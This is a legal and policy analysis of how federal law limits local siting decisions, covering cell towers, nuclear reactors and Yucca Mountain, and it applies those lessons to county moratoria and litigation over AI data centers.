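In *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a locality that rejects a cell tower must give its reasons in writing. It may put them in the minutes rather than the denial letter, but must release them at essentially the same time as the denial. The city council in Roswell, Georgia, had rejected a 108-foot tower designed to look like a tree and sent a short letter two days later that gave no reasons. It published detailed minutes 26 days after the letter, when the company had only four days left to sue, and the Court ruled that this was too late. A lawyer named Palmore told eWeek that courts need something to review when a company challenges a denial.

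Congress went further for changes to existing towers. Under Section 6409 of the Spectrum Act of 2012, a locality "may not deny, and shall approve" a request to add, remove or replace equipment if the work does not substantially change the tower's dimensions. The FCC gives localities 60 days to act, and its rules treat the request as granted if they miss the deadline. The locality can decide only whether the request qualifies, so the law limits more than the process.

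Much of the later litigation has been about what qualifies. A change counts as substantial if it defeats a tower's disguise, such as fake branches. In 2020 the FCC defined disguise narrowly, excluding requirements such as keeping a tower behind a line of trees. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the agency should have gone through a formal rulemaking first. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supports stronger preemption, argues that the ruling gave localities more room to refuse upgrades because of how they look.

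In 2018 the FCC set deadlines for localities to decide on applications for small cells, the compact antennas that companies mount on streetlights and utility poles for fifth-generation (5G) mobile service. Localities had 60 days for existing structures and 90 for new ones. The FCC also limited fees to a locality's reasonable costs and required rules on appearance to be reasonable, published in advance and no stricter than those for other infrastructure. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the deadlines and fee limits. It struck down the comparison with other infrastructure because the statute bars unreasonable discrimination only among companies that offer equivalent services.

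A separate FCC order in 2018 addressed moratoria under section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state and local rules that prohibit telecommunications services, whether wired or wireless. The FCC concluded that section 253 presumptively forbids express pauses on accepting or approving applications, as well as delays so unreasonable or indefinite that they have the same effect. The Ninth Circuit upheld this order too. Even so, Keene, New Hampshire, Easton, Connecticut, and Hawaii County adopted temporary bans on 5G equipment in 2020.

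It is hard to tell how much difference these rules have made. The FCC cites an industry figure that the number of small cells has grown 110% since 2018, but companies were rolling out 5G in those years and would have built many of them anyway. American Action Forum's *Broadband Permitting Reform*, which favors deadlines, cites better evidence. After Congress set deadlines for federal agencies reviewing communications projects on federal land, average processing time fell by 57% between 2018 and 2022. However, deadlines may work differently for a county board facing angry neighbors, and a faster decision may still be a denial.

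### The FCC's readings now carry less weight

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the deference it had relied on in the Arlington case. Courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means, although they may find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can still give an agency discretion, either explicitly or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable".

Federal law allows only appeals courts to review most FCC orders directly, and only for a short time after the agency issues them. Many trial courts had concluded that they had to follow an order once that time had passed. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge in a civil enforcement suit must interpret the statute independently and is not bound by the agency's reading.

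The tower rules still stand after these rulings. *Loper Bright* kept earlier decisions that relied on deference as precedents, which helps protect the 2009 deadlines. The FCC can also argue that the phrase "reasonable period of time" gives it discretion. Its broad reading of "effect of prohibiting" looks more vulnerable to challenge, because a trial judge can now prefer the older test based on gaps in coverage.

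The FCC nonetheless proposed to go further in September 2025, when it opened the wireless proceeding. Chairman Brendan Carr described the effort in an FCC (2025) statement as "dusting off our permitting reform playbook". The agency asked whether to extend the small-cell rules to full-size towers, and whether to treat an application as granted when a locality misses its deadline, which it had declined to do in 2018. It also asked whether to preempt specific local ordinances, including several that require a company to prove a gap in coverage.

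Counties and cities objected. NACo's *FCC considers preemption of local authorities in broadband permitting process* sets out the concerns of the National Association of Counties. The FCC refused local governments' request for more time to reply (FCC (2026)). It then planned for final rules to take effect on November 2, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026), but it does not appear to have adopted them by early December.

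The FCC is handling wired networks separately. In June 2026 it planned to propose that a locality taking more than 120 days to act on a permit would be presumed to have prohibited service (Law360, *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*). Industry and local governments still disagreed strongly when comments came in that September (Neenan 2026, *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting*).

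Congress could settle many of these questions itself. The American Broadband Deployment Act, sponsored by Representative Buddy Carter of Georgia, would write the deadlines into the statute and presume approval when a locality misses one. It would replace section 332(c)(7) entirely but keep the heading about preserving local zoning, according to a House committee report. *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill* (Neenan, 2026) reported on December 2 that Carter does not expect the bill to pass this session. A Senate permitting package includes only a narrow part of it (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill* (2026)).

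### Limiting the process instead of removing the decision

Law professor Ashira Ostrow named this approach in *Process Preemption in Federal Siting Regimes* (2011), which deals with facilities that the country needs but neighbors don't want. If localities have full control, each has a reason to refuse and hope that another accepts, but if the federal government decides instead, it loses the locality's knowledge of the site and residents lose their say. Under process preemption, Congress sets rules for how a locality decides and courts enforce them, but the locality still makes the choice.

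This arrangement has lasted for thirty years, which suggests that both sides can accept it. Towns still refuse towers, and companies have built national networks. But the line between process and substance has moved. A deadline is about process, while a cap on fees or a rule about appearance affects what the locality may decide. If the FCC starts treating applications as granted when a locality misses the deadline, a small planning office could lose its veto because it has too many applications to review. Congress left the key words vague, so the FCC and the courts have largely determined how much power localities kept.

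### Does telecommunications law already cover data centers?

WilmerHale's *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes an argument that developers might try. Section 253 protects telecommunications services, and some data centers exist mainly to connect networks. In a "carrier hotel", phone and internet companies install equipment side by side and exchange traffic. The owner of such a building might claim that a county's refusal prohibits a telecommunications service. One court decision gives this claim a little support. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that section 253 protected Crown Castle, which builds networks that mobile carriers use, even though the carriers, not Crown Castle, served the public.

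The argument is much weaker for AI data centers. The law defines telecommunications as transmitting the user's information without changing it. An AI model produces something new in response to a question, so it looks like an "information service", a category outside section 253. In January 2025 a federal appeals court put even ordinary broadband access in that category. A developer would also have to show that the refusal materially inhibits a service, which is difficult when the same building could go in the next county. Section 332(c)(7) does not apply, because it covers only wireless facilities.

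The FCC has also asked whether state and local AI rules might effectively prohibit wireless service, since mobile companies use AI to manage their networks, or "prevent deployment of AI infrastructure". It invited legal theories that would let it preempt such rules. Local government groups asked the agency to reject the idea as premature, according to POTs and PANs' *Cell Tower Regulation Changes?*. The theory might reach a state law that interferes with how a phone company runs its network, but applying it to a county's zoning decision about a 500 MW campus that trains AI models would be a stretch. The FCC can preempt only within its jurisdiction, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* explains, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to the agency on how far that jurisdiction extends. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to preempt such zoning decisions.

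### A version for data centers

Christian Britschgi suggested in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026 that the 1996 Act could be a precedent. Housing advocates have had some success getting states to override local zoning, but Britschgi doubts this will work for data centers, because governors are turning against them too. That leaves the federal government, since the Trump administration still supports data centers.

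One possible version of the law would look like this:

| Subject | Rule for AI data centers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Local power | Localities keep the decision on where data centers go and how large they are, subject to the limits below | The state could still take the decision away |
| Discrimination | No unreasonable preference between developers of similar facilities | Sites differ greatly in power and water supply |
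| Prohibition | No ban across a whole locality, whether express or in effect | One county's refusal rarely prevents any AI service |
| Time | 150 days for most projects and one year above 100 MW; the clock pauses while information is missing | Grid and water studies can take longer |
| Reasons | A written refusal, with reasons and substantial evidence | Elected boards now need little evidence to refuse a rezoning |
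| AI risk | No refusal over risks from AI models that meet federal safety rules | Congress has not enacted such rules |
| Remedy | A lawsuit within 30 days; the court can order a new decision or a permit | Delay is far more expensive than for a tower |

The requirement to support a refusal with evidence would probably make the biggest practical difference. A refusal to rezone farmland would no longer stand just because it was "fairly debatable". The board would need evidence in the record, such as a noise study or traffic counts. With that evidence it could still refuse the campus, but it might lose in court if it refused because angry residents filled the meeting.

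The rule against prohibition is the hardest to adapt to data centers. A tower has to stand near the people it serves, so one town's refusal can leave a gap in coverage. American Action Forum argues that a large city's slow permits can discourage companies from building networks in the smaller towns around it. But a data center refused in one county can usually be built in another. Congress could therefore prohibit only bans that cover a whole county or state. It would then have to decide whether a county with no suitable land for a campus has imposed such a ban.

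Congress would also have to deal with moratoria. If it copied the FCC's 2018 order, most existing local moratoria would presumably be illegal. A gentler rule would let a county announce a moratorium but would not stop the clock on applications, which is how the FCC has treated tower moratoria since 2014. The county would then have a year to write its rules for a large campus and would have no reason to renew the moratorium indefinitely.

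Deciding what should happen when a county misses a deadline is also hard. The table leaves out automatic approval because a county should not end up with a 500 MW campus through a clerical failure. But a developer can lose a great deal of money during a lawsuit, and under *Abrams*, a remedy copied from the cell tower law would probably not include damages. Developers would likely press Congress for automatic approval, as phone companies have.

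An executive order from December 2025 may also affect the design. Snell & Wilmer's *Building in Arizona's Data Center Boom* (2026) explains that the order told officials drafting a proposal to preempt state AI laws to leave out data center infrastructure, except for "generally applicable permitting reforms". Deadlines for all large industrial projects might fit that exception, but a law written only for data centers probably would not. The order does not bind Congress.

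### If AI risk were treated like radio emissions

The emissions clause would matter most if Congress copied the tower law for AI data centers. If "risks from AI models" replaced "radio emissions", a county could still refuse a campus because the generators are loud. It could not refuse the campus, or attach safety conditions to the permit, because the county board thinks the models could be dangerous. Some localities already impose similar conditions on towers. Fountain Hills, Arizona, lets its officials order random radiation tests at the company's expense, and the FCC has asked whether to limit such requirements. A county that required an AI company to publish safety test results before opening a campus could expect a similar challenge.

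The case for such a clause is reasonable. A county planning board cannot judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, just as it cannot judge the health effects of radio waves. Blocking the data center might also achieve little, because the company could train the same model elsewhere.

But the 1996 Act that limited local power over cell towers also told the FCC to finish its rules on radio exposure, and it protects a tower only if the tower complies with them. AI has no equivalent federal rules. If Congress wrote a similar clause for AI and kept this condition, the clause would have no effect until federal safety rules existed, and counties could keep raising AI safety. Without the condition, the clause would forbid localities to act on a risk that no binding federal rule controls.

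The clause would also cause disputes about motives. The FCC has asked whether to preempt local setbacks, such as the 300-foot buffer around homes and schools that the city council in San Mateo, California, proposed, on the theory that they are meant to limit exposure to radio waves. Data center developers could challenge local decisions in the same way. If residents spent a hearing talking about human extinction and the board then rejected the project because of noise, the developer would argue that noise was a pretext. The board could best defend its decision with a good noise study.

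A county might not lose much power, because ordinary zoning law probably does not let it refuse a building over AI risk. States would lose more. The emissions clause binds them as well as localities, and a state's police power is broad enough to cover dangers to public safety. A copy of that clause for data centers would stop a state legislature from refusing them on safety grounds, even if the legislature had the expertise that a county board lacks.

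## Nuclear plants and waste: safety to Washington, need and cost to the states

Congress gave the federal government sole authority to judge whether a nuclear reactor is safe, and left the states to judge whether they need its electricity, what it will cost and where it can be built. Either the federal government or a state can block a reactor, but only for reasons within its own authority.

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own reactors under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission. It left state power over the generation and sale of electricity unchanged. In 1959 Congress allowed the commission to hand control of some less dangerous materials, but not reactors, to willing states. It also added a clause preserving state and local power to regulate for "purposes other than protection against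 radiation hazards". In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### California's halt on new reactors

A reactor's used fuel stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years. Owners of early reactors kept it on site in small pools of water because they expected to reprocess it. When the fuel was not reprocessed, the pools began to fill, and a full pool could force a reactor to shut down. In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of the waste permanently.

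Two utilities sued. One of them, Pacific Gas & Electric, had spent at least $10 million before filing its first notice with the state. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the halt. The result surprised many observers because the Court deferred to the federal regulator in its two other nuclear cases that term, according to the summary of Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983).

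Under the justices' test, when the federal government occupies a whole field, a state law is invalid if federal law regulates its subject "in any way". The majority found that the federal government had occupied all of nuclear safety, except for limited powers that Congress had expressly given the states. A halt based on safety would therefore have been invalid, and it would also have contradicted the NRC's judgment that companies could keep building reactors while the waste problem remained unsolved.

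California won because it gave an economic reason for its law. Without a disposal method, nobody could estimate storage costs or rule out expensive shutdowns, so a new plant was a poor financial risk for the state's electricity customers. The legislative committee behind the law had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related".

The utilities had grounds to doubt this. The legislature had passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that voters rejected in June 1976. Proposition 15 would also have barred new plants, and it cited the threat of harm to California's land and people. The justices replied that they were reviewing only the law the legislature had passed, which required that a disposal method exist but left the federal government to judge whether it was safe.

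The justices declined to look further into California's motives, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. They also thought the search would be pointless, because a state could already block reactors one at a time by refusing, on economic grounds, the certificate that a new power plant needs. If states misused that power, Congress could take it away. Congress had just passed up a chance to end California's halt on new reactors. In 1982 the Senate adopted an amendment declaring that a new federal waste law satisfied requirements like California's, but the House left it out, and so did the final act.

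Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state should be able to refuse reactors out of fear of a meltdown. In his view, federal authority covered how to build and run a reactor, and the states could still choose whether to have one. The NRC decides whether a reactor is safe enough, but it does not weigh the danger against the risks and costs of the state's other choices. If the state had to ignore the danger too, only the utility that wanted to build would make that comparison. Blackmun's rule, which the other seven justices rejected, would also have let California's legislators discuss safety openly.

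Under the majority's rule, a state can refuse a reactor but cannot require it to be safer. The Court said that California could not regulate how companies build or run a plant, even for economic reasons. A federal appeals court had already struck down Minnesota's limits on radioactive discharges in 1971.

### Whether a state's motives matter

The Supreme Court returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, at Coles Hill, Virginia. It planned to mill the ore into a usable form and store the radioactive leftovers, called tailings, nearby. The NRC regulates milling and tailings everywhere, but on private land its authority begins only after the ore leaves the ground.

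Virginia's legislature had imposed a one-year moratorium on uranium mining in 1982. The next year it extended the moratorium until it set up a permit program, which it never did. The company argued that the ban was really aimed at the dangers of milling and tailings, which federal law leaves to the NRC to regulate. Virginia accepted this claim for its motion to dismiss.

The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three, but no opinion had a majority. The three opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, differ mainly over motive:

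| Opinion | Does the state's reason matter? |
|---|---|
| Gorsuch, with Thomas and Kavanaugh | Generally no: courts should look at what the state did. An inquiry may be proper when a state bars something at the core of federal control, such as building a reactor |
| Ginsburg, with Sotomayor and Kagan | Not here, because federal law leaves mining on private land unregulated. It may matter in other cases |
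| Roberts, with Breyer and Alito (dissenting) | Yes: a state may not use a power it has in order to regulate something reserved to Washington |

Justice Gorsuch worried that lawyers would question governors and legislators under oath, which would encourage secrecy, and that judges would strike down one state's law while upholding an identical law elsewhere. Chief Justice Roberts worried about evasion, because a state has many indirect ways to block a nuclear project. He therefore thought a state's purpose matters most when its law appears to be about something else.

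SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* concluded that the case left the role of legislative purpose unclear. But six justices agreed that a state may forbid an activity that federal law does not regulate, even if this prevents a later, federally regulated activity from taking place there.

Suppose Congress put a federal agency in charge of the safety of AI models but did not regulate data centers. A state that refused a 500 MW campus would then be in Virginia's position, and a court would probably not ask for its reasons. If the agency also licensed data centers, the state would be in California's position and would need a reason other than AI safety for refusing.

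### Can a state simply give another reason?

The California case suggests that a state worried about safety can get what it wants by citing economic reasons, but this has not always worked. Utah tried to keep out a nuclear waste storage site with laws that restricted the police and fire services counties could provide to it and removed its investors' limited liability. A federal appeals court struck down these laws in 2004. In 2013 another appeals court found that a Vermont statute was a pretext for regulating radiation safety at a nuclear plant.

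Unlike Utah's laws, California's dealt with the need for power plants and their cost, which states had regulated for decades, and its halt would end once the stated problem was solved. Utah's laws are hard to explain except as a way to keep the waste out. Courts seem to accept a reason other than safety when the state could plausibly have acted on that reason alone. Many of the reasons counties give for data center moratoria, such as noise, water and electricity costs, would easily meet that standard. Counties also have less need to find a reason other than safety, because the federal government has not taken over the regulation of AI safety as it did with nuclear safety.

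But when a state or county gives another reason for blocking a project, a developer can solve the stated problem without addressing the real one. If a federal disposal site had opened, California's halt could have ended even if its residents still feared a meltdown. In the same way, a developer could meet a county's stated objections by buying quieter generators and paying for its own power supply, without making the AI models inside the data center any safer.

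### Yucca Mountain: an override without a repository

Congress treated nuclear waste differently from reactors. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 told the Department of Energy to find a site for a permanent underground repository and gave the chosen state a formal right to object. The department initially had to study at least three candidate sites. If a state's objection blocked one, the president had a year to recommend another. In 1987 Congress ordered the department to consider only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, and repealed the requirement to recommend a replacement, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

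After the president recommends the site, the state's governor or legislature has 60 days to send Congress a notice of disapproval with its reasons. The objection blocks the site unless Congress passes a joint resolution approving it within 90 days of continuous session, which takes a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. To keep a few opponents from stalling the vote, the act takes the resolution out of committee after 60 days and limits Senate debate to ten hours. The act also requires the department to give Nevada, which opposed the site, grants to review the project and do its own testing.

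The president recommended Yucca Mountain in February 2002, and Nevada's governor used the state's right to object on April 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Repository Siting*. The resolution overriding the objection became law about fifteen weeks later, on July 23.

The override let the project go forward, but the department still needed an NRC license and money from Congress every year, and Nevada kept fighting the project in the courts and in Washington. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who opposed the repository, led the Senate's Democrats from 2005 to 2017. The Obama administration suspended the project. President Trump's first administration asked for money to revive it in three successive budgets, and Congress refused each time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Yucca Mountain is still the only site that federal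 law authorizes, and it has no funding.

The act required the department to start removing waste from reactor sites by January 31, 1998, and reactor owners sued when it missed the deadline. By September 2025 the government had paid them $12.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026). The waste now sits at 80 sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor. In Science News's *A Supreme Court ruling on nuclear waste spotlights U.S. storage woes*, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane said the United States is "at the back of the pack".

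In 2026 the federal government began looking for states willing to store nuclear waste, as part of a White House plan to move past Yucca Mountain (Northey and Camacho (2026), in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*). In July, Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho signed agreements to explore hosting nuclear campuses that could include waste disposal. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* page describes these as "voluntary federal-state partnerships". Nevada's senators planned a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently (Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*), and Nevada Democrats were still pressing for repeal in October (Boger (2026), in *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*). The five states have agreed only to keep talking, so it is too early to say whether asking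 for consent works better.

Yucca Mountain shows that a legal override does not guarantee construction, but data centers may face less difficulty. The repository was a federal project that any later Congress or president could stop by withholding money. A data center developer has its own money and wants to open quickly, so removing a county's veto is more likely to get the project built. Still, the Utah storage site, a private project, won in court and obtained a federal license but never opened. A data center that overcomes a county's refusal still needs its other approvals, and opponents can contest many of these.

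### Where the comparison with AI fails

The division of power over nuclear plants depended on conditions that AI does not meet, so a similar division may not work for AI data centers. It looks attractive, and it would leave the safety of AI models to Washington and land, water and electricity to the states and counties.

The most important difference is that a nuclear regulator already existed when Congress let private companies own reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission was eight years old, had staff who understood the technology, and could license and inspect plants. No federal body has comparable powers over AI models, although there are proposals to create one. Barring states from acting on AI safety today would leave the same gap as copying the cell tower law's emissions clause without federal safety rules.

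Courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that leaves a gap like this. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court thought it "almost inconceivable" that Congress had left nobody to judge the economics of nuclear plants. Gorsuch reasoned similarly in 2019 that the company's reading would probably leave neither the federal government nor the states able to regulate the radiation risks of uranium mining. A court is therefore unlikely to infer that AI safety belongs to Washington alone, though Congress could say so expressly.

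When the federal government has exclusive control, states cannot make up for lax enforcement by the federal regulator. For its first two decades of licensing private reactors, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Minnesota lost its stricter discharge limits during that period. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 so that promotion would not compromise safety. States would have the same problem if Congress gave one agency sole authority over AI safety and also told it to speed up the industry.

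Nuclear and AI hazards also differ in how far they reach. The Fukushima disaster in Japan forced evacuations as far as 30 miles from the plant, so a state that refuses a reactor spares its residents much of the danger from it. A dangerous AI model can harm people far from the data center where it was trained, so a state that refuses the data center leaves its residents exposed if the company trains the model in another state. Blackmun's argument that a state should be free to decline a risk is therefore weaker for AI.

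The spread of weapons material is the nuclear hazard that most resembles AI, since it can also do harm far from its source. Congress has kept that material under federal control since the 1940s, and states have never gained much influence over it by refusing power plants.

The states' role is also hard to copy for data centers. States could judge the need for a reactor because they already decided which power plants to allow. A data center buys power instead of supplying it, and in most states no official decides whether the public needs one. A state that wanted an economic veto like California's would first have to pass a law creating one.

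## County and city moratoria on data centers

Since 2025, hundreds of counties and cities have adopted moratoria or other restrictions on data centers that go beyond ordinary zoning decisions, often because their zoning codes did not mention data centers. A moratorium is quick to adopt, but a court can strike it down for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the data center.

In each of the four disputes below, a developer sued and the local government's refusal or pause did not last, though the Imperial County project is still blocked.

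| Place | What the local government did | Developer's main argument | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Adopted a moratorium of up to a year, May 2026 | Texas counties have no power to do this | County rescinded it; developer dropped the suit |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Refused to rezone farmland, 2025 | The township was unlawfully excluding a land use | Township settled and let the project proceed |
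| Chatham County, North Carolina | Adopted a one-year moratorium, February 2026 | County had already confirmed that the site allowed a data center | Judge exempted the project |
| Imperial County, California | Adopted an emergency moratorium, June 2026 | County had not proved an immediate threat | Court struck it down, but the project needs an environmental review |

### Hill County: no zoning power

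Texas counties, unlike cities, typically cannot zone land. Goldenstein (2026) reports in The Texas Tribune that almost half of the state's planned data centers would be in unincorporated areas, outside any city, compared with 12% of existing ones.

Hill County, a rural county in north Texas, voted three to two for a moratorium on data centers on May 12, 2026. The developer RCM Hill had contracts to buy more than 800 acres there for over $80 million and planned a 1,235 MW campus. The company sued in federal court on May 27 for $100 million. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) alleges that the county attorney told the commissioners they had no authority to adopt a moratorium, and that two of the three who voted for it had just called it illegal.

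RCM Hill was in a hurry because ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was preparing a one-time study that would allocate power to large projects. To stay in the study, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval or needed none. RCM Hill had a letter from the county's top official, County Judge Shane Brassell, confirming that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permits. The company argued that the moratorium prevented it from making the attestation, so it would be out of the study by late July and the project would be delayed by a year or more. If this is right, a county with no zoning power could have delayed a very large campus even if a court later found the moratorium unlawful.

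The commissioners voted unanimously on June 4 to rescind the moratorium, just over three weeks after adopting it according to the dates in the complaint, though Goldenstein said two weeks. They replaced it with a checklist for data center developers that Brassell said was based on various state statutes. RCM Hill later dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Brassell still called the moratorium a success because some less desirable projects left and the county learned about others it had not known of. The city of San Marcos, Texas, turned away a data center more easily because it could refuse to rezone the land.

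### Saline Township: a refusal that ended in a settlement

In 2025 the board of Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, Michigan, which has zoning power, refused to rezone farmland for a data center campus proposed by the developer Related Digital. The company sued, arguing that the township was practicing exclusionary zoning. Michigan law generally forbids a locality to exclude a land use completely where there is a demonstrated need for it, much as federal law bars localities from prohibiting wireless service. The township settled, and the project went ahead. The utility DTE Electric then won approval for a special contract to supply the campus with 1,383 MW, which Bommarito describes as one of the largest single loads ever proposed in the state.

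No court decided whether the refusal was lawful. The township might have won, since judges usually defer to a board that declines to rezone. But a small township facing a much richer developer has to weigh that chance against its legal bills and the risk that, if it loses, the project will go ahead without conditions. A developer's lawsuit can therefore defeat a local veto even if no court rules on the case.

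Developers don't always fight this hard. In Howell Township, also in Michigan, a proposal for a $1 billion campus backed by Meta led to a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request.

### Chatham County: a permit that came first

In Chatham County, North Carolina, the dispute was about what the county told a developer before adopting its moratorium. The developer, Eco TIP West, owns a site that the county rezoned for heavy industry in 2018 as part of a "megasite" that state and local officials were promoting to manufacturers. The company planned a 750 MW data center there that would include cryptocurrency mining.

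In October 2025 the utility, Duke Energy, wanted confirmation that the zoning allowed a data center. The company's lawyer told the county that the project would lose its place in the queue for power without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. According to Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), planning staff replied the same day that the zoning allowed data processing by right if the site had public water and sewer service. The next day they confirmed that the site had both.

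On February 11, 2026, the Chatham County commissioners adopted a 12-month moratorium and declined to exempt the project. The company sued in April, saying it had spent more than $11 million in reliance on county and state approvals. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) also reports the company's claim of vested rights.

North Carolina's moratorium statute requires a county to state the problem, explain what alternatives it considered and why they would not work, and justify the length of the pause. The statute also exempts projects that already have building permits, accepted applications for special use permits or vested development plans. Eco TIP West had a zoning letter, which does not clearly fit any of these categories. It argued that the letter was legally a development permit and became binding when nobody appealed it within 30 days.

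A state judge has since exempted the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Law360 also describes the judge as having rejected the moratorium, so it is unclear whether the moratorium still applies to anyone else. Other counties should probably be more careful with routine letters. Planning staff answered a zoning question within a day, apparently without consulting the elected board, and the answer became a central part of the case against the county.

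Chatham County has promised to post its research and draft rules online during its moratorium. On October 28 the chair of the county board joined activists in asking Governor Josh Stein for a statewide moratorium (Taylor 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The organizers counted Chatham as the sixth county to make this request. Another was Forsyth, where a proposed local moratorium had failed a few weeks earlier after the county attorney raised the risk of lawsuits (Laissle 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). A statewide moratorium would move that legal risk from the counties to the state.

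### Imperial County: proof of an emergency

Imperial County, California, allowed a data center and then tried to stop it, according to *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center* (Brennan, 2026). The building would cover nearly a million square feet and be the largest data center in the state. County officials had treated its permits as ministerial, much like by-right approvals, and ministerial permits do not trigger California's environmental review.

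By April 2026, Imperial County residents were collecting signatures to recall two county supervisors and considering a ballot measure to ban data centers on county land. In June the supervisors voted unanimously to freeze all data center projects through July, according to *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (Suzuki, 2026).

California lets a county adopt an emergency moratorium, effective immediately, by a four-fifths vote of its board. It lasts 45 days and can be extended to a total of two years. The board must find in writing that there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and courts read those words narrowly. In 2019 an appeals court held that a developer's early inquiries and meetings with city staff were not such a threat. The developer in Imperial County argued that public opposition did not qualify either.

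The court agreed that the evidence for Imperial County's data center moratorium was too thin and struck it down, according to Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*. The county had said it wanted time to study the effects of large data centers. That would be a sufficient reason in many states, but California's emergency procedure requires more. The county is drafting a new moratorium to meet the court's objections.

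The developer still cannot build, because in a separate case Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the county's original approval in September and ordered an environmental review (Suzuki (2026), in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). The county had reviewed the parts of the project in isolation, and the court rejected its claim that the permits were ministerial (Dodd (2026), in *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review*). So far a state environmental law has delayed the project more than the county's moratorium has.

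Approvals can also fail over small mistakes. SoftwareSeni's *NC Rebellion*, a company blog post, describes a North Carolina rezoning that became void because the public notice was mistimed. Local governments also win some court cases. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property right it had (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can sue again.

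### How well localities write their moratoria

Bommarito's survey suggests that many other moratoria have similar weaknesses. Bommarito collected about 4,400 documents and identified 222 moratoria in 30 states as of April 2026, about 207 of which cover data centers. Ohio, Michigan and Georgia account for more than 40% of the total. Localities adopted 130 in the first four months of 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025. The total includes some proposed measures, so somewhat fewer were in force.

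Bommarito also compared the law in all 50 states. Thirteen authorize moratoria by statute, with varying limits. Wisconsin allows twelve months plus one six-month extension, and does not let county boards use the statute. Oregon requires 45 days' notice to a state agency before the final hearing. Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia forbid local moratoria on data centers, and most other states leave the question to general local powers and case law. Michigan and Georgia, two of the three most active states, are in this last group.

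Bommarito analyzed the texts of 348 moratoria, a set that overlaps with the 222. About 59% did not define the use they were pausing, and 77% contained no exemptions. Only about one in five had the detailed findings that courts expect. In the disputes above, Imperial County lost because of weak findings, and Chatham County lost over a project it had refused to exempt. Better drafting would not have helped Hill County, which lacked the power to adopt any moratorium.

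About 64% of the texts promised a study, and the median pause was one year. Mason, Michigan, ended a 90-day moratorium in less than five weeks, once it had adopted a new zoning district for technology. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 and has extended it several times. WilmerHale advises developers that the rules a locality writes during a pause may matter more than the pause itself, because they will govern later projects.

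About 40% of the moratorium texts cite a gap in the local code as a main reason for the pause. The specific harms they name most often are to the environment, the power grid and water. Bommarito sorts the reasons into twelve categories, none of which is the risk from AI models. DeKalb County's list is typical: diesel emissions, water demand, stormwater, noise and electricity rates. Local governments do not give distrust of AI companies as an official reason, though it may well be why some residents oppose data centers.

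### Do restrictions stop projects?

Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, tried to measure what the restrictions achieve. The study matches 2,191 data center projects with 603 local restrictions adopted through October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. The restrictions come from an updated version of Bommarito's data, so the two studies' counts are not independent. Sources for 234 of the 603 restrictions still needed checking.

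Miklian counts 445 counties as restricted. A county is included if even one city or township in it adopts a restriction, so fewer than 445 county governments may have acted. Among the restrictions that Miklian matched to projects, cities adopted more than counties did.

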